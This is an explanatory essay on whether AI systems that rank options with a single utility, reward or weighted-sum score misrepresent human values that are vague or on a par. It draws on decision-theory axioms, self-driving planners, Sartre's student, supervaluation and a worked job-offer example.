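# Does an AI system with one sharp value ordering misrepresent indeterminate human values?

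## What are a sharp ordering and an indeterminate value?

An AI system that has to choose between actions usually gives each one a numerical score and takes the action with the best score. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so such a system treats one option in every pair as better, or the two as exactly equal. People often cannot rank options this way. Someone with two job offers, or a patient with two possible treatments, may know everything relevant about both and still find that neither is better, though they don't seem equal either. Whether the system then misrepresents what the person values depends on why the person's comparison fails, and philosophers disagree about that.

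### Orderings and numbers

The basic relation in an ordering is "at least as good as". A is better than B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. They are equal if each is at least as good as the other. *Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two options A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. A *sharp ordering* is a ranking that satisfies completeness, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

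Ranking two options as equal is different from not ranking them at all, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone who is equally satisfied with an apple and a banana has judged the two to be equal. Someone comparing justice with mercy may have no ranking of them at all, an example the paper takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

A utility function gives each option a real number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. Such a function can exist only if the ordering is complete, meaning that for any A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. This is because one of any two real numbers is at least as large as the other, so either u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A). A utility function therefore cannot represent an ordering that leaves some pair of options unranked.

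John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this in the 1940s to choices under risk, where the options are lotteries over outcomes. Their theorem rests on four axioms, the first of which is completeness. Transitivity requires that any option at least as good as B is also at least as good as everything that B equals or beats. Independence requires that mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. So no such function exists for a person whose preferences are incomplete.

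The same requirement applies to rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function, together with a rule for discounting later rewards, reproduces them. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, concludes that a system with one overall reward function cannot leave any options unranked. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, argue more generally that if some options lack a ranking, single real numbers cannot represent their values accurately.

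A designer can still write a reward function for a person whose preferences have gaps. The system will run, and its numbers will yield a complete ranking, but the theorems show that this ranking can't match the person's own everywhere. Designers have good reasons to accept the mismatch. One reason, given in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), is that a single reward separates what the system should achieve from the mechanics of its environment, which helps when the environment is complex or unknown.

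### Scalarisation in a self-driving car

Most tasks have several objectives, and a designer has to get from those to one number. The name for this step is *scalarisation*, and the usual method is a weighted sum. Self-driving cars are a clear case, since the planning software has to pick one trajectory out of many at every moment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, plan a lane change by minimising

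w_s × (safety cost) + w_c × (comfort cost) + w_e × (efficiency cost).

The safety cost grows with exposure to near-collisions during the manoeuvre. The comfort cost adds up squared accelerations, and the efficiency cost is the distance the car loses by slowing down. These quantities have different units, so the weights set how many metres of lost progress are worth a given amount of jolting.

Another planner shows how a small change in one weight can change how a car drives. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, score each candidate trajectory from 0 to 1 on comfort, progress and time to collision, then average the scores with weights of 2, 5 and 7. (A separate multiplier sets the total to zero if a trajectory fails outright on safety.) Suppose two trajectories pass every safety check. A gentle one scores 0.9 on comfort, 0.6 on progress and 0.8 on time to collision, and a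 brisk one scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.75. Their weighted averages are about 0.743 and 0.768, so the car drives briskly. If the weight on comfort were 3 instead of 2, the averages would be about 0.753 and 0.750, and the car would drive gently. Le Large and colleagues justify their weights by saying that time to collision is the most immediate safety signal, progress is the main objective and comfort is a tiebreaker. Those reasons support the order of the weights, but they fit 3, 5 and 7 about as well as 2, 5 and 7.

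Wang seems right that engineers use these weighted sums for pragmatic reasons, and that no one claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) report in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* that developers typically tune such weights by experiment before deployment and then leave them fixed. Their own system lets a passenger's remark, such as "I am feeling dizzy", change the weights during the drive. The alternative is to look for *Pareto-optimal* options, which nobody can improve on one objective without a loss on another. The planner in *Optimization-Based Trajectory Planning for Tractor-Trailer Vehicles on Curvy Roads* (2025) uses a weighted sum because searching for Pareto solutions would complicate the problem.

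### Sartre's student and the small-improvement test

The standard example of a comparison that resists this treatment comes from Sartre's (1946) lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism*. A pupil in wartime France lived alone with his mother, and his brother had died in 1940. He could leave to fight with the Free French or stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. Staying would do a definite good to one person, while leaving would serve a far larger cause with an effect he could hardly foresee. Sartre thought no doctrine, Christian or Kantian, could settle the choice.

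Some of the difficulty is uncertainty about what would happen, but Wang argues that a perfect forecast would not remove all the difficulty. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he could still find neither option better. In a *hard comparison*, neither option seems better and the two do not seem equal. (Authors also call the options "incommensurate" or "incommensurable", or speak of a "hard case".) A hard comparison need not involve high stakes or anguish. Wang's other example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

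Why not say that the two options are equal, and let the student toss a coin? The *small-improvement test* is meant to answer this. Take the option of leaving and improve it a little, say by making the crossing to Britain slightly safer. Then:

1. Neither leaving nor staying is better than the other.
2. Leaving with the safer crossing is better than leaving.
3. Leaving with the safer crossing is still not better than staying.

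If leaving and staying were exactly equal, anything better than leaving would also be better than staying. Leaving by the safer crossing is better than leaving by the original one (the second step), but it is not better than staying (the third step). So leaving and staying are not exactly equal.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome (2022) compares staying with many versions of leaving, ranked from a hopelessly dangerous crossing at the bottom to an easy crossing and a large contribution to the liberation at the top. Staying is clearly better than the versions at the bottom and clearly worse than those at the top, with a zone of hard comparisons in between. Exact equality would take up only a single point on this line, because any step up from it would make leaving better, but the test shows that the zone is wider than a point.

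According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954 for preferences, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in 1986. In his example, a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one. The argument's weak point is its first step. Several philosophers accept that nobody can truly assert that one career is better, but deny that it is therefore false that one is. On their reading, the argument still counts against a settled judgement that the careers are equally good, but it leaves open which relation holds between them instead.

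### Four explanations, and what a sharpening is

There are four main explanations of a hard comparison.

- Ignorance: one of better, worse and equal does hold, and people do not know which. More knowledge would settle the student's question, though it may be knowledge that nobody can get.
- Incomparability, which was Raz's view of the two careers: all three relations fail to hold, and no other takes their place. There is then nothing positive to say about how the options compare overall.
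- Vagueness: "better" has borderline cases, as many ordinary words do, and in a hard comparison it is indeterminate which of the three relations holds. This view, *vague betterness*, is Broome's.
- Parity: the options are comparable, yet determinately neither better, worse nor equal. Chang calls such options *on a par* and proposes parity as a fourth value relation.

Much of the recent literature contrasts parity with vagueness. The usual example of vagueness is the word "bald". A man with no hair on his head is bald and a man with thick hair is not, but some men in between are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Counting their hairs does not help, because the unclarity comes from the word.

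We can make "bald" precise by stipulation. "Has fewer than 5,000 hairs" is one *sharpening* of the word, and "has fewer than 10,000 hairs" is another. An *admissible sharpening* respects every clear case and every logical link between cases. "Has fewer than ten million hairs" is not admissible, because it would make every man bald, including men who clearly are not. A rule that counts one man as bald but not another who differs only in having less hair is not admissible either, because if the first man is bald, the second must be too.

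Broome uses a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in 1975. In this theory, a vague statement is definitely true if and only if it is true on every sharpening. Applied to value, and with "determinately" replacing Broome's "definitely", this means that one option is *determinately better* than another if it is better on every admissible sharpening of "better".

On this theory, an "or" statement can be determinately true even when none of its parts is. Every sharpening of "bald" draws a line somewhere, so "he is bald or he is not bald" is true on all of them, and therefore determinately true, even of a borderline man. If every admissible sharpening of "better" is a sharp ordering, then "A is better than B, or worse, or equal" is also determinately true, even when none of its three parts is. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can therefore accept completeness and still hold that many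 comparisons have no settled answer, but someone who believes in parity rejects the whole three-part statement for options that are on a par.

### The job offers

A small numerical case helps to keep these ideas apart. Someone is weighing job offers and cares about two things, interest and security, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The score of an offer is w times its interest plus (1 − w) times its security, where w is the weight on interest. Her values rule out extreme weights. Any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, and nothing about her makes one figure in that range more correct than the rest. (The exact ends of the range are a simplification; in a real person they would presumably be blurred too.)

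| Offer | Interest | Security | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 | Beats B when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 6.40 | w is above 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 5.60 | – |
| A+ | 8.4 | 4 | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.64 | w is above about 0.476 |
| A- | 7.8 | 3.8 | 5.40 | 5.80 | 6.20 | w is above 0.525 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 5.40 | w is above 0.625 |

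A scores 4 + 4w and B scores 8 − 4w, so A scores higher when w exceeds 0.5. Acceptable weights lie on both sides of 0.5, so the comparison is hard, and the small-improvement test confirms this. A+ is the same job as A with slightly more interesting work, and it outscores A at every acceptable weight. The improvement lowers the break-even weight against B only from 0.5 to about 0.476, so B still scores higher at some acceptable weights, such as w = 0.45, where it leads A+ by 6.2 to 5.98. To outscore B at every acceptable weight, A would need an interest score above 10, which is off the scale.

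A system that maximises a score needs a single w. With w at 0.5, A and B tie, and A+ beats B. With w at 0.55, A beats B by 6.2 to 5.8. Both are sharp orderings, and both match the woman's ranking wherever all her acceptable weights give the same ranking, such as A above A- and B above C. They differ from her ranking, or from each other, only on pairs like A and B. On vague betterness, each acceptable weight is an admissible sharpening of "better job for her". The table fits parity equally well, and on that view no w gives the true relation between A and B.

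### Disagreement and trade-offs

People often confuse hard comparisons with disagreement. Suppose one adviser is sure w should be 0.7 and another is sure it should be 0.3. The first scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.2, while the second scores A at 5.2 and B at 6.8. They disagree, but neither finds the comparison hard. A comparison can also be hard when everyone agrees. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree about all the relevant values, are certain of them, and also agree that no single set of precise weights is correct. They have nothing left to dispute or find out, but the comparison is still hard. The choice Sartre's student faced was hard whether or not anyone disagreed with him. A method that merges many people's opinions into one ranking therefore addresses disagreement rather than hard comparisons, even if the same system faces both.

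The other confusion is about trade-offs. A comparison can be easy even when each option is better in some respect. C is the more interesting job, by 7 to 4, and B is the more secure, by 8 to 3, but B is determinately better because it beats C at every acceptable weight. C would come out ahead only if w were above 0.625. Wang gives a more extreme example, the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, but nobody hesitates. Whether a comparison is hard depends on the particular pair of options, and the difference in kind between interest and security is not enough to make it hard.

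For this reason, a list of Pareto-optimal options does not identify the hard comparisons. If B and C are the only offers, neither is at least as good as the other in both respects, so a Pareto filter keeps both, just as it would keep A and B. The filter also does not distinguish a hard comparison from a tie. A shopper might be choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal whether the shopper is exactly indifferent between them or finds the comparison hard, but adding a grape to one bundle would settle the choice only if the shopper were exactly indifferent.

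## If human values are vague, is one acceptable sharpening faithful to them?

Suppose vague betterness is the right account of the woman with the job offers. A system that uses one of her acceptable weights, say 0.55, ranks A above B, although her values leave that comparison open. Choosing by this ranking doesn't conflict with anything determinately true of her values. But telling her that A is the better job misrepresents her values, because it presents an open comparison as settled.

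### Truth on every sharpening

The definition of "determinately better" comes from Fine's theory of vagueness, called *supervaluation*. In this theory, a claim is determinately true if and only if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and determinately false if and only if it is false on every one. A claim that is true on some and false on others is indeterminate, as "A is better than B" is for the woman.

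The theory keeps all the theorems of ordinary logic but has some odd results. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, models conflicts between values in the same way as the table of job offers, with a weighted sum and a range of acceptable weights. On this model, the correct weight is determinately somewhere in the range, but no weight in the range is determinately correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a standard complaint about statements of this kind. Every sharpening of "child" sets a day on which a person stops being a child, so a supervaluationist has to assert that such a day exists. When pressed, the supervaluationist adds that there is no sharp threshold, and critics question the point of the original assertion. The same complaint applies to a system that tells someone "Exactly one weight is right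 for you". The statement would be determinately true on this theory, but most people who heard it would try to find that weight.

A system can be faithful to vague values in three respects. It is *faithful in choice* if it never chooses an option that is determinately worse than another available one. It is *faithful in report* if it states only comparisons that hold and makes clear which of them are determinate. It is *faithful in structure* if it internally marks which comparisons are determinate. A motion planner that outputs only steering commands makes no reports, so it can be judged only on choice and structure. An assistant that recommends a job and explains why can fail in all three respects.

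### Why one sharpening is enough for choice

The argument that a single sharpening is faithful in choice is short:

1. If X is determinately better than Y, then X is better than Y on every admissible sharpening.
2. The system's ordering is an admissible sharpening.
3. So whenever X is determinately better than Y, the system ranks X above Y.
4. The system never picks an option when something it ranks higher is on offer, so it never picks Y when X is available.

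Where human values don't settle a case, the system's verdict is true on at least one acceptable sharpening of those values, the system's own, so the verdict is not determinately false.

Two systems can satisfy the argument and still disagree. At w = 0.45, A scores 5.8 and B scores 6.2, so a system with that weight takes B. At w = 0.55 the scores are reversed, and the system takes A. Neither system would take C over A or B, since C scores only 4.8 at the lower weight and 5.2 at the higher. A system with w = 0.7 is unfaithful in choice. If B and C are the only offers, it scores C at 5.8 and B at 5.2 and takes C, which is worse for her at every acceptable weight. If A+ were also on offer, the system would take it and appear faithful, so a short record of sensible choices does not prove that a weight is acceptable.

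Maximising one acceptable sharpening meets a slightly stricter standard than the definition of faithfulness in choice requires. A third job, M, that scores 5.9 on both interest and security would score 5.9 at any weight. M beats A when w is below 0.475 and beats B when w is above 0.525, so it is not determinately worse than either. But at every acceptable weight A or B scores at least 6.0, so M is never the best of the three. An agent that only avoided determinately worse options could pick M, whereas an agent that maximises an acceptable score never will. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, discusses a principle that excludes options like M by requiring a permissible action to be best on at least one way of resolving the indeterminacy. Some people would find M attractive as a compromise, but if their values favour balance, a weighted sum with a fixed range of weights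 is the wrong model of those values.

### One utility function or a set of them

The earlier theorems ruled out a utility function that matches an incomplete ordering in both directions, so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X is at least as good as Y, but not one that matches in a single direction. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order (a consistent ranking that may have gaps) extends to a complete order that keeps all the original rankings. For a finite list of options, you can build the complete order by taking an unranked pair, ranking either option above the other, adding whatever rankings transitivity then requires, and repeating until no gaps remain. No step creates a contradiction, because that would require the option placed lower to have already ranked above the other, and the pair was unranked.

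The woman's determinate ranking of the five offers runs A+, A, A-, C from the top, with B above C but unranked against the other three. It has four complete extensions without ties, one for each place that B can take above C. Each corresponds to some acceptable weight. Among the acceptable weights, B comes first when w is below about 0.476 and fourth when w is above 0.525. A weight of 0.7 puts B last, below C, so it does not give an extension.

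Robert Aumann proved a similar result for lotteries in 1962. If incomplete preferences satisfy independence and a mild continuity condition, some utility function gives X a higher expected value than Y whenever the person prefers X to Y. The converse fails because the function also ranks pairs that the person does not. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result that holds in both directions by using a set of utility functions instead of one. They showed that, under a stronger continuity condition, the person regards X as at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected value as Y.

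For the job offers, a set of two functions is enough, one giving the scores at w = 0.4 and the other the scores at w = 0.6. Each option's score is linear in w, so an option that outscores another at both values also outscores it at every value in between. B outscores C at both values, so B is determinately better than C. A and B each score higher at one of the two values, so neither is determinately better than the other.

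An extension of someone's determinate ranking is not always an admissible sharpening, because a sharpening must also preserve the links between cases. Suppose there are two more offers, D with 7 for interest and 5 for security, and E with 3 and 9. Choosing between D and E means trading four points of interest against four points of security, just as it does with A and B, so at any weight D beats E exactly when A beats B. All four jobs score 6.0 at w = 0.5, and no pair among them is settled, so every ranking of the four counts as an extension. One of those rankings puts A above B and E above D. No weight yields it, because it favors interest over security in one pair and security over interest in an identical trade. A system that followed this ranking would never pick a determinately worse job from any menu of these four, but it would not be following a sharpening of her values. A weighted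 sum rules out this inconsistency, but learning a separate score for each option does not.

Szpilrajn's and Aumann's results and the 2004 result apply whatever the reason for the gaps. If A and B are on a par, the woman's ranking still has a gap there, the same extensions fill it, and a system that maximises one of them never picks a worse option over a better one. So an observer who sees only the system's choices can't tell whether it serves a person whose values are vague or one whose options are on a par.

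### Is it permissible to choose A?

Avoiding determinately worse options may not be enough to make a choice permissible. Broome assumes that when betterness alone determines what someone ought to do, choosing one of two options is permissible if and only if the other is not better. Job A is better at weights above 0.5 and job B is better at weights below 0.5, so each choice is impermissible at some weights. Whichever job the system chooses, it is therefore indeterminate whether that choice is permissible.

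Williams responds by distinguishing two kinds of permission. Strong permission is the ordinary kind, and it is indeterminate whether A or B has it. An option has weak permission if it is not determinately impermissible in the strong sense. Choosing such an option is immune to what Williams calls neutral criticism, because anyone who condemns the choice has to take a side on a question with no settled answer. The best option on an admissible sharpening always has weak permission. (M does not, because it is determinate that one of the other two jobs is better.)

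Williams uses a thought experiment to explain why it is difficult to treat the right weight as an unknown number and work with averages. Alpha is about to enter a machine that disrupts people so badly that it is indeterminate whether he will be Omega, the person who steps out. He cares only about his own future, and he can pay 100 dollars now so that Omega receives thousands. Investing is worth +100 to him if he is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing is worth +10 or −90. If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, he could average the figures, get 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he knows everything relevant and still has no probabilities to average with.

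If betterness is vague, there is no fact about which weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct for the woman. An engineer might instead treat her weight w as unknown, with every value in that range equally likely, and rank the jobs by expected score. Because the scores are linear in w, each job's expected score is its score at w = 0.5, so the engineer would get a sharp ordering. The method seems principled, but it assumes that one weight is correct and the engineer just doesn't know which.

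Williams considers two rules for acting without averages. *Caprice* permits any option that is best on some sharpening, so it permits an agent to follow the same sharpening every time, as a system with a fixed weight does. *Randomize* is stricter and requires the agent to choose each option with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. A system with a fixed weight breaks that rule because it takes the same job every time. This is a weak objection to fixed weights, because Williams wants a model that makes sense of agents who choose inconsistently under indeterminacy, and says the paper does not try to show that such inconsistency is right.

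Randomize also needs a way of measuring shares, and the choice of measure changes the answer. A beats B at half of the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the same range is expressed as the exchange rate between interest and security, w/(1 − w), it runs from about 0.67 to 1.5, and A beats B when the rate is above 1, which is 60% of the range. Broome's view that permissibility comes in degrees avoids this problem. A+ beats B at every weight where A does, and at some others, so choosing A+ over B is closer to being permissible than choosing A over B, and this comparison doesn't require a measure.

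It remains an open question what guidance an indeterminate permission gives. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, finds no consensus and sorts the possible answers into three families. Some treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, some give up classical logic, and some, including one that Williams has developed, keep classical logic and have the agent make a judgement call. Bales (2017) offers a counterexample to two existing answers about when an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing. (A series of choices brings a further problem, because Broome argues that someone can act impermissibly over the series although no single choice is determinately impermissible.)

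The judgement-call answer raises a difficulty for systems that act for other people. On Williams's account, someone who acts under indeterminacy is committed to the judgement that would justify the act. So when the woman takes job A, she makes up her mind that A is better. A system that takes the job for her makes up her mind for her. She might welcome that when choosing between two nearly identical commutes, but much less when choosing between two careers. The argument for faithfulness in choice shows only that the outcome won't be determinately worse than an alternative.

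### Stating that A is better

When the system goes on to tell the woman "A is better for you", it makes a claim that is true at some acceptable weights and false at others. On supervaluation this claim is not true. A defender might ask why truth should require every sharpening, when most of them, or even one, might do. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, answer with a theorem. They treat sharpenings as "perspectives", each of which makes every sentence true or false, and ask what rules could combine the perspectives' verdicts into an overall truth. They impose five conditions:

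- The rule gives a result for every combination of logically coherent perspectives.
- Anything that follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- If the perspectives agree about every sentence, their shared verdicts are the overall truth.
- The overall status of a sentence depends only on the status of that sentence on each perspective.
- Every perspective can make a difference in at least one case.

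The only rule that satisfies all five is the unanimity rule of supervaluation, under which a sentence is true overall if and only if it is true on every perspective.

Majority rule violates the second condition. Suppose jobs differ in interest, security and pay, and there are three acceptable weightings, each giving a different objective half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Job X scores 3, 2 and 1 on these objectives, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. X beats Z on two of the weightings, Z beats Y on two, and Y beats X on two. A system that reported whatever most weightings support would tell the user that X is better than Z, Z better than Y, and Y better than X.

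Such cycles can't arise with only two objectives, because the acceptable weights lie along a line. List and colleagues show that majority verdicts are then consistent and match those of the middle perspective. For the woman's jobs, that is the ordering at w = 0.5. But few real systems have only two objectives. Requiring more than a simple majority can also prevent cycles, but the result from List and colleagues implies that the threshold has to rise with the number of options. To guarantee consistency, it must be above two thirds for three options and above nine tenths for ten, so for long lists the rule comes close to requiring unanimity.

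List and colleagues prove that no rule can make every comparison either true or false and also satisfy their other conditions. If a designer keeps that demand and drops the condition that every perspective can make a difference, the only rules left pick one perspective and ignore the rest, which they call a "dictatorship of one perspective". They connect this result with epistemicism, the view defended by Timothy Williamson that vague words have sharp boundaries which people cannot know. A system that presents its complete ranking as the truth treats its own weight as the one perspective that counts. If epistemicism is correct, there is a true weight, but an engineer who picked 0.55 for convenience has no reason to think it is 0.55.

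The fourth condition is the easiest of the five to doubt. It lets "A is better than B, or worse, or equal" be true when none of the three options is true, and some philosophers reject that result. Dropping the condition allows many other rules, including one that chooses the overall verdicts with the fewest total disagreements with the perspectives. Such a rule can give a designer a good reason to call one ordering the best single summary of someone's values, which is a weaker claim than saying that every comparison in the summary is true. List and colleagues take no stand on whether such rules are plausible accounts of truth.

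On a rival theory, *subvaluationism*, a statement is true if it is true on at least one sharpening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this theory mirrors supervaluation so closely that formal considerations seem not to favour either. The system's statement "A is better" would then be true, but so would "B is better", and each would also be false. Telling the woman only that A is better would leave out the equally true statement that B is better, so subvaluationism doesn't make the report faithful.

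A better defence is that by "better" the system means only "scores higher with a weight of 0.55". That statement is true, but it answers a different question from the one she asked. The encyclopedia makes the same point about whether removing one head from a two-headed man counts as decapitation. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" would only change the topic to one that sounds the same. A system can avoid the problem by saying which weight it used and that other weights would be equally acceptable. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* describes a hiring committee that stipulates that research counts for exactly one third of a candidate's merit. A committee needs some figure to add up the scores, and nobody is deceived as long as everyone remembers that the figure was stipulated and doesn't read the total as a discovery about who is the better philosopher.

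Learning that a case is borderline also changes what people are willing to assert. In the encyclopedia's example, a professor says that Martha is a woman, then learns that she is young enough to be a borderline case and replaces the statement with a more hedged one. The woman with the job offers would presumably do the same if she had told a friend that A was better and then learned that the ranking depended on an arbitrary choice of weight. She has reason to want that information before she resigns from her current job.

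### Reasons that a stipulation leaves in place

Could the designer's choice of a weight make it true that A is better? Chang thinks stipulation can settle borderline cases of ordinary vague words, but not hard comparisons. Her example of a borderline case is Herbert, a man for whom it is indeterminate whether he is bald. She thinks someone who has to classify him can settle the question by tossing a coin, which leaves nothing further to ask.

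*Against metaphysics by fiat* (Zeller 2025) argues that she is wrong about Herbert. Stipulation might work where the rules have run out. If a ball lands exactly on the goal line and the rules don't cover the case, there is no reason to call it a goal and no reason not to, so a free decision might settle it. Herbert's case is different because he resembles both men who are clearly bald and men who are clearly not. Each resemblance is a reason for one of the two answers, and both remain after the coin lands. Stipulating that he is bald would have to outweigh his likeness to the men who aren't, and Zeller doubts that a mere decision can do that.

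Zeller supports this with experiments on colour words. People shown a series of patches running from orange to yellow tend to call a middle patch yellow if they started at the orange end, and not yellow if they started at the yellow end. Zeller takes this as evidence that people respond to similarities on both sides and find one or the other more striking depending on what they have just seen, but concedes that the results also fit the theory that the meaning of "yellow" shifts with context. The experiments show how people classify patches, not how they ought to, so the argument also needs the premise that people who classify by similarity are not making a systematic mistake. That premise seems reasonable, but Chang could deny it.

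Zeller discusses words such as "bald", but the argument seems at least as strong for "better". A's more interesting work is a reason to take A, and B's security is a reason to take B. Setting w at 0.55 removes neither reason. Elson agrees with Chang that an arbitrary pick can settle what to do, but says it will still be indeterminate whether the pick was correct.

Many borderline cases are also lopsided. In Williams's example, someone must give a box of goods to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good for the arts, or to a homeless charity, where it would relieve 25 units of suffering. The weight on the arts can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on relieving suffering. At 0.4 the homeless charity wins by 15 to 8, and at 0.6 the arts charity wins by 12 to 10. The two are equal at about 0.556, so a little over three quarters of the range favours the homeless charity. Zeller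 thinks that the reasons on the two sides are unequal in such cases, so stipulating in favour of the weaker side is even harder to defend. Chang objects that counting sharpenings is a form of majority rule and has no bearing on whether the word applies. Such shares depend on the choice of measure, which gives her objection some force but does not affect Zeller's simpler claim that there are reasons on both sides.

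Williams describes how the leftover reasons affect the person who chooses. Someone who can rescue only one of two cats from a burning house may feel terrible about the other, but can be sure of having done as well as possible. After an important choice under indeterminacy, a person can reasonably keep wondering whether it was right, and Williams thinks that deciding by coin toss would be callous. A system running at w = 0.5 gives A and B the same score, so it treats the two careers like the two cats. Its choice may still be faithful, but if it tells the woman that the jobs are equally good and that she may as well toss a coin, it misrepresents her situation, because the jobs are equally good at only one of the infinitely many acceptable weights.

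A designer can accept Zeller's argument and still fix a weight so that the system can act. Zeller separates the practical question of what to do with Herbert from the question of whether he is bald, and allows that people may reasonably answer the practical question differently.

### Marking what is settled

A sharp ordering is not faithful in structure when some comparisons are open, because it represents them in the same way as settled ones. The size of the gap between two scores need not show which comparisons are settled. In the job example, at w = 0.55, A scores 6.2, A- scores 6.0 and B scores 5.8. The comparison between A and A- is settled, since A- is worse in both respects, yet the gap is smaller than in the open comparison between A and B. If the system called a comparison "close" whenever the scores were within 0.3 of each other, it would apply that label to the settled comparison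 but not to the open one. A system that holds only these scores also has no basis for telling the woman which of its rankings would stay the same under a different acceptable weight.

Keeping two scores for each job, at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, would solve the problem if the acceptable range had sharp ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates blurred ends with twilight, which is borderline between day and night but itself has no clear beginning. This is called *higher-order vagueness*, meaning that some cases are borderline cases of being borderline. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, consider it an illusion and point out that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders reply that the phrase makes sense but people avoid it because it is confusing, just as they avoid repeating the word "million" in a number.

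If higher-order vagueness is real, it affects the comparison between B and C. B is better at every weight below 0.625, so if it is unclear whether 0.63 is an acceptable weight, it is also unclear whether B is determinately better than C. A system that keeps scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 treats the comparison as settled, while one that keeps scores at 0.35 and 0.65 treats it as open. Both systems draw a sharp line around the acceptable weights where her values have none, so they repeat, on a smaller scale, the false precision they were supposed to remove. Both are still much closer to her values than a single score, because they get the clearly open comparison between A and B right.

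Faithfulness in choice depends much less on the blurry ends of the range. The argument for it needs only one clearly acceptable weight, wherever the range ends. A weight of 0.5 is inside the range on any reasonable way of drawing the ends, while at 0.6 it may be unclear whether the system is faithful. This gives designers a practical reason to avoid weights near the ends, but it doesn't show that a middle weight is truer. A weight slightly outside the range may also do no harm. If the range ends exactly at 0.6, a system with w = 0.62 still never makes a determinately bad choice among the five offers in the table. It would make one only if offered a pair of jobs with a break-even weight between 0.6 and 0.62.

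## If options are on a par, what does a sharp ordering get wrong?

A system that ranks job A above job B is right at some acceptable weights if betterness is vague, but wrong at every weight if the jobs are on a par. Parity makes "A is better than B", "B is better than A" and "A and B are equally good" all determinately false, and any sharp ordering has to include one of them. A sharp ordering is also wrong about how B compares with A+ and A-. Even the best sharp ordering of the five offers gets three of the ten pairs wrong.

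### How parity could be possible

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation by elimination. She first uses the small-improvement test to show that some options are neither better, worse nor equal. She then argues that some of these options are still comparable, and finally that they are not just borderline cases of "better".

Arguing for parity requires a definition of "comparable" that doesn't rule it out from the start. Chang distinguishes positive relations, which describe how two things are related (such as "much worse than"), from negative ones, which describe how they are not (such as "not worse than"). She counts two things as comparable if at least one positive relation holds between them, which leaves open how many such relations there are. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and call any other pair incomparable. These people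 miss equality, and she thinks people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" miss parity in the same way.

Chang uses an example about taste to answer the objection that people simply misjudge hard comparisons, and that one of the usual three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds without their knowing it. A person tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be ignorant of, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. A sceptic can accept this about drinks and deny it about careers, where nobody has the same authority. Chang replies that people who have studied two careers or two candidates thoroughly often have positive evidence that neither is better, and that the sceptic has to explain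 why they would all be mistaken. That seems a fair demand, though the sceptic may be able to meet it.

### The chaining argument

Mozart and Michelangelo are Chang's main example. Suppose that neither was more creative than the other, and that the small-improvement test shows they were not equally creative either. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad one. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise identical. The argument then runs up the line:

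1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
2. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
3. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.
4. None of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so some other positive relation does.

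The job offers form a similar chain. B is better than C, so the two are comparable. C becomes A if we raise its interest from 7 to 8 in tiny steps, and then its security from 3 to 4. If no single step can make the job incomparable with B, then A and B are comparable.

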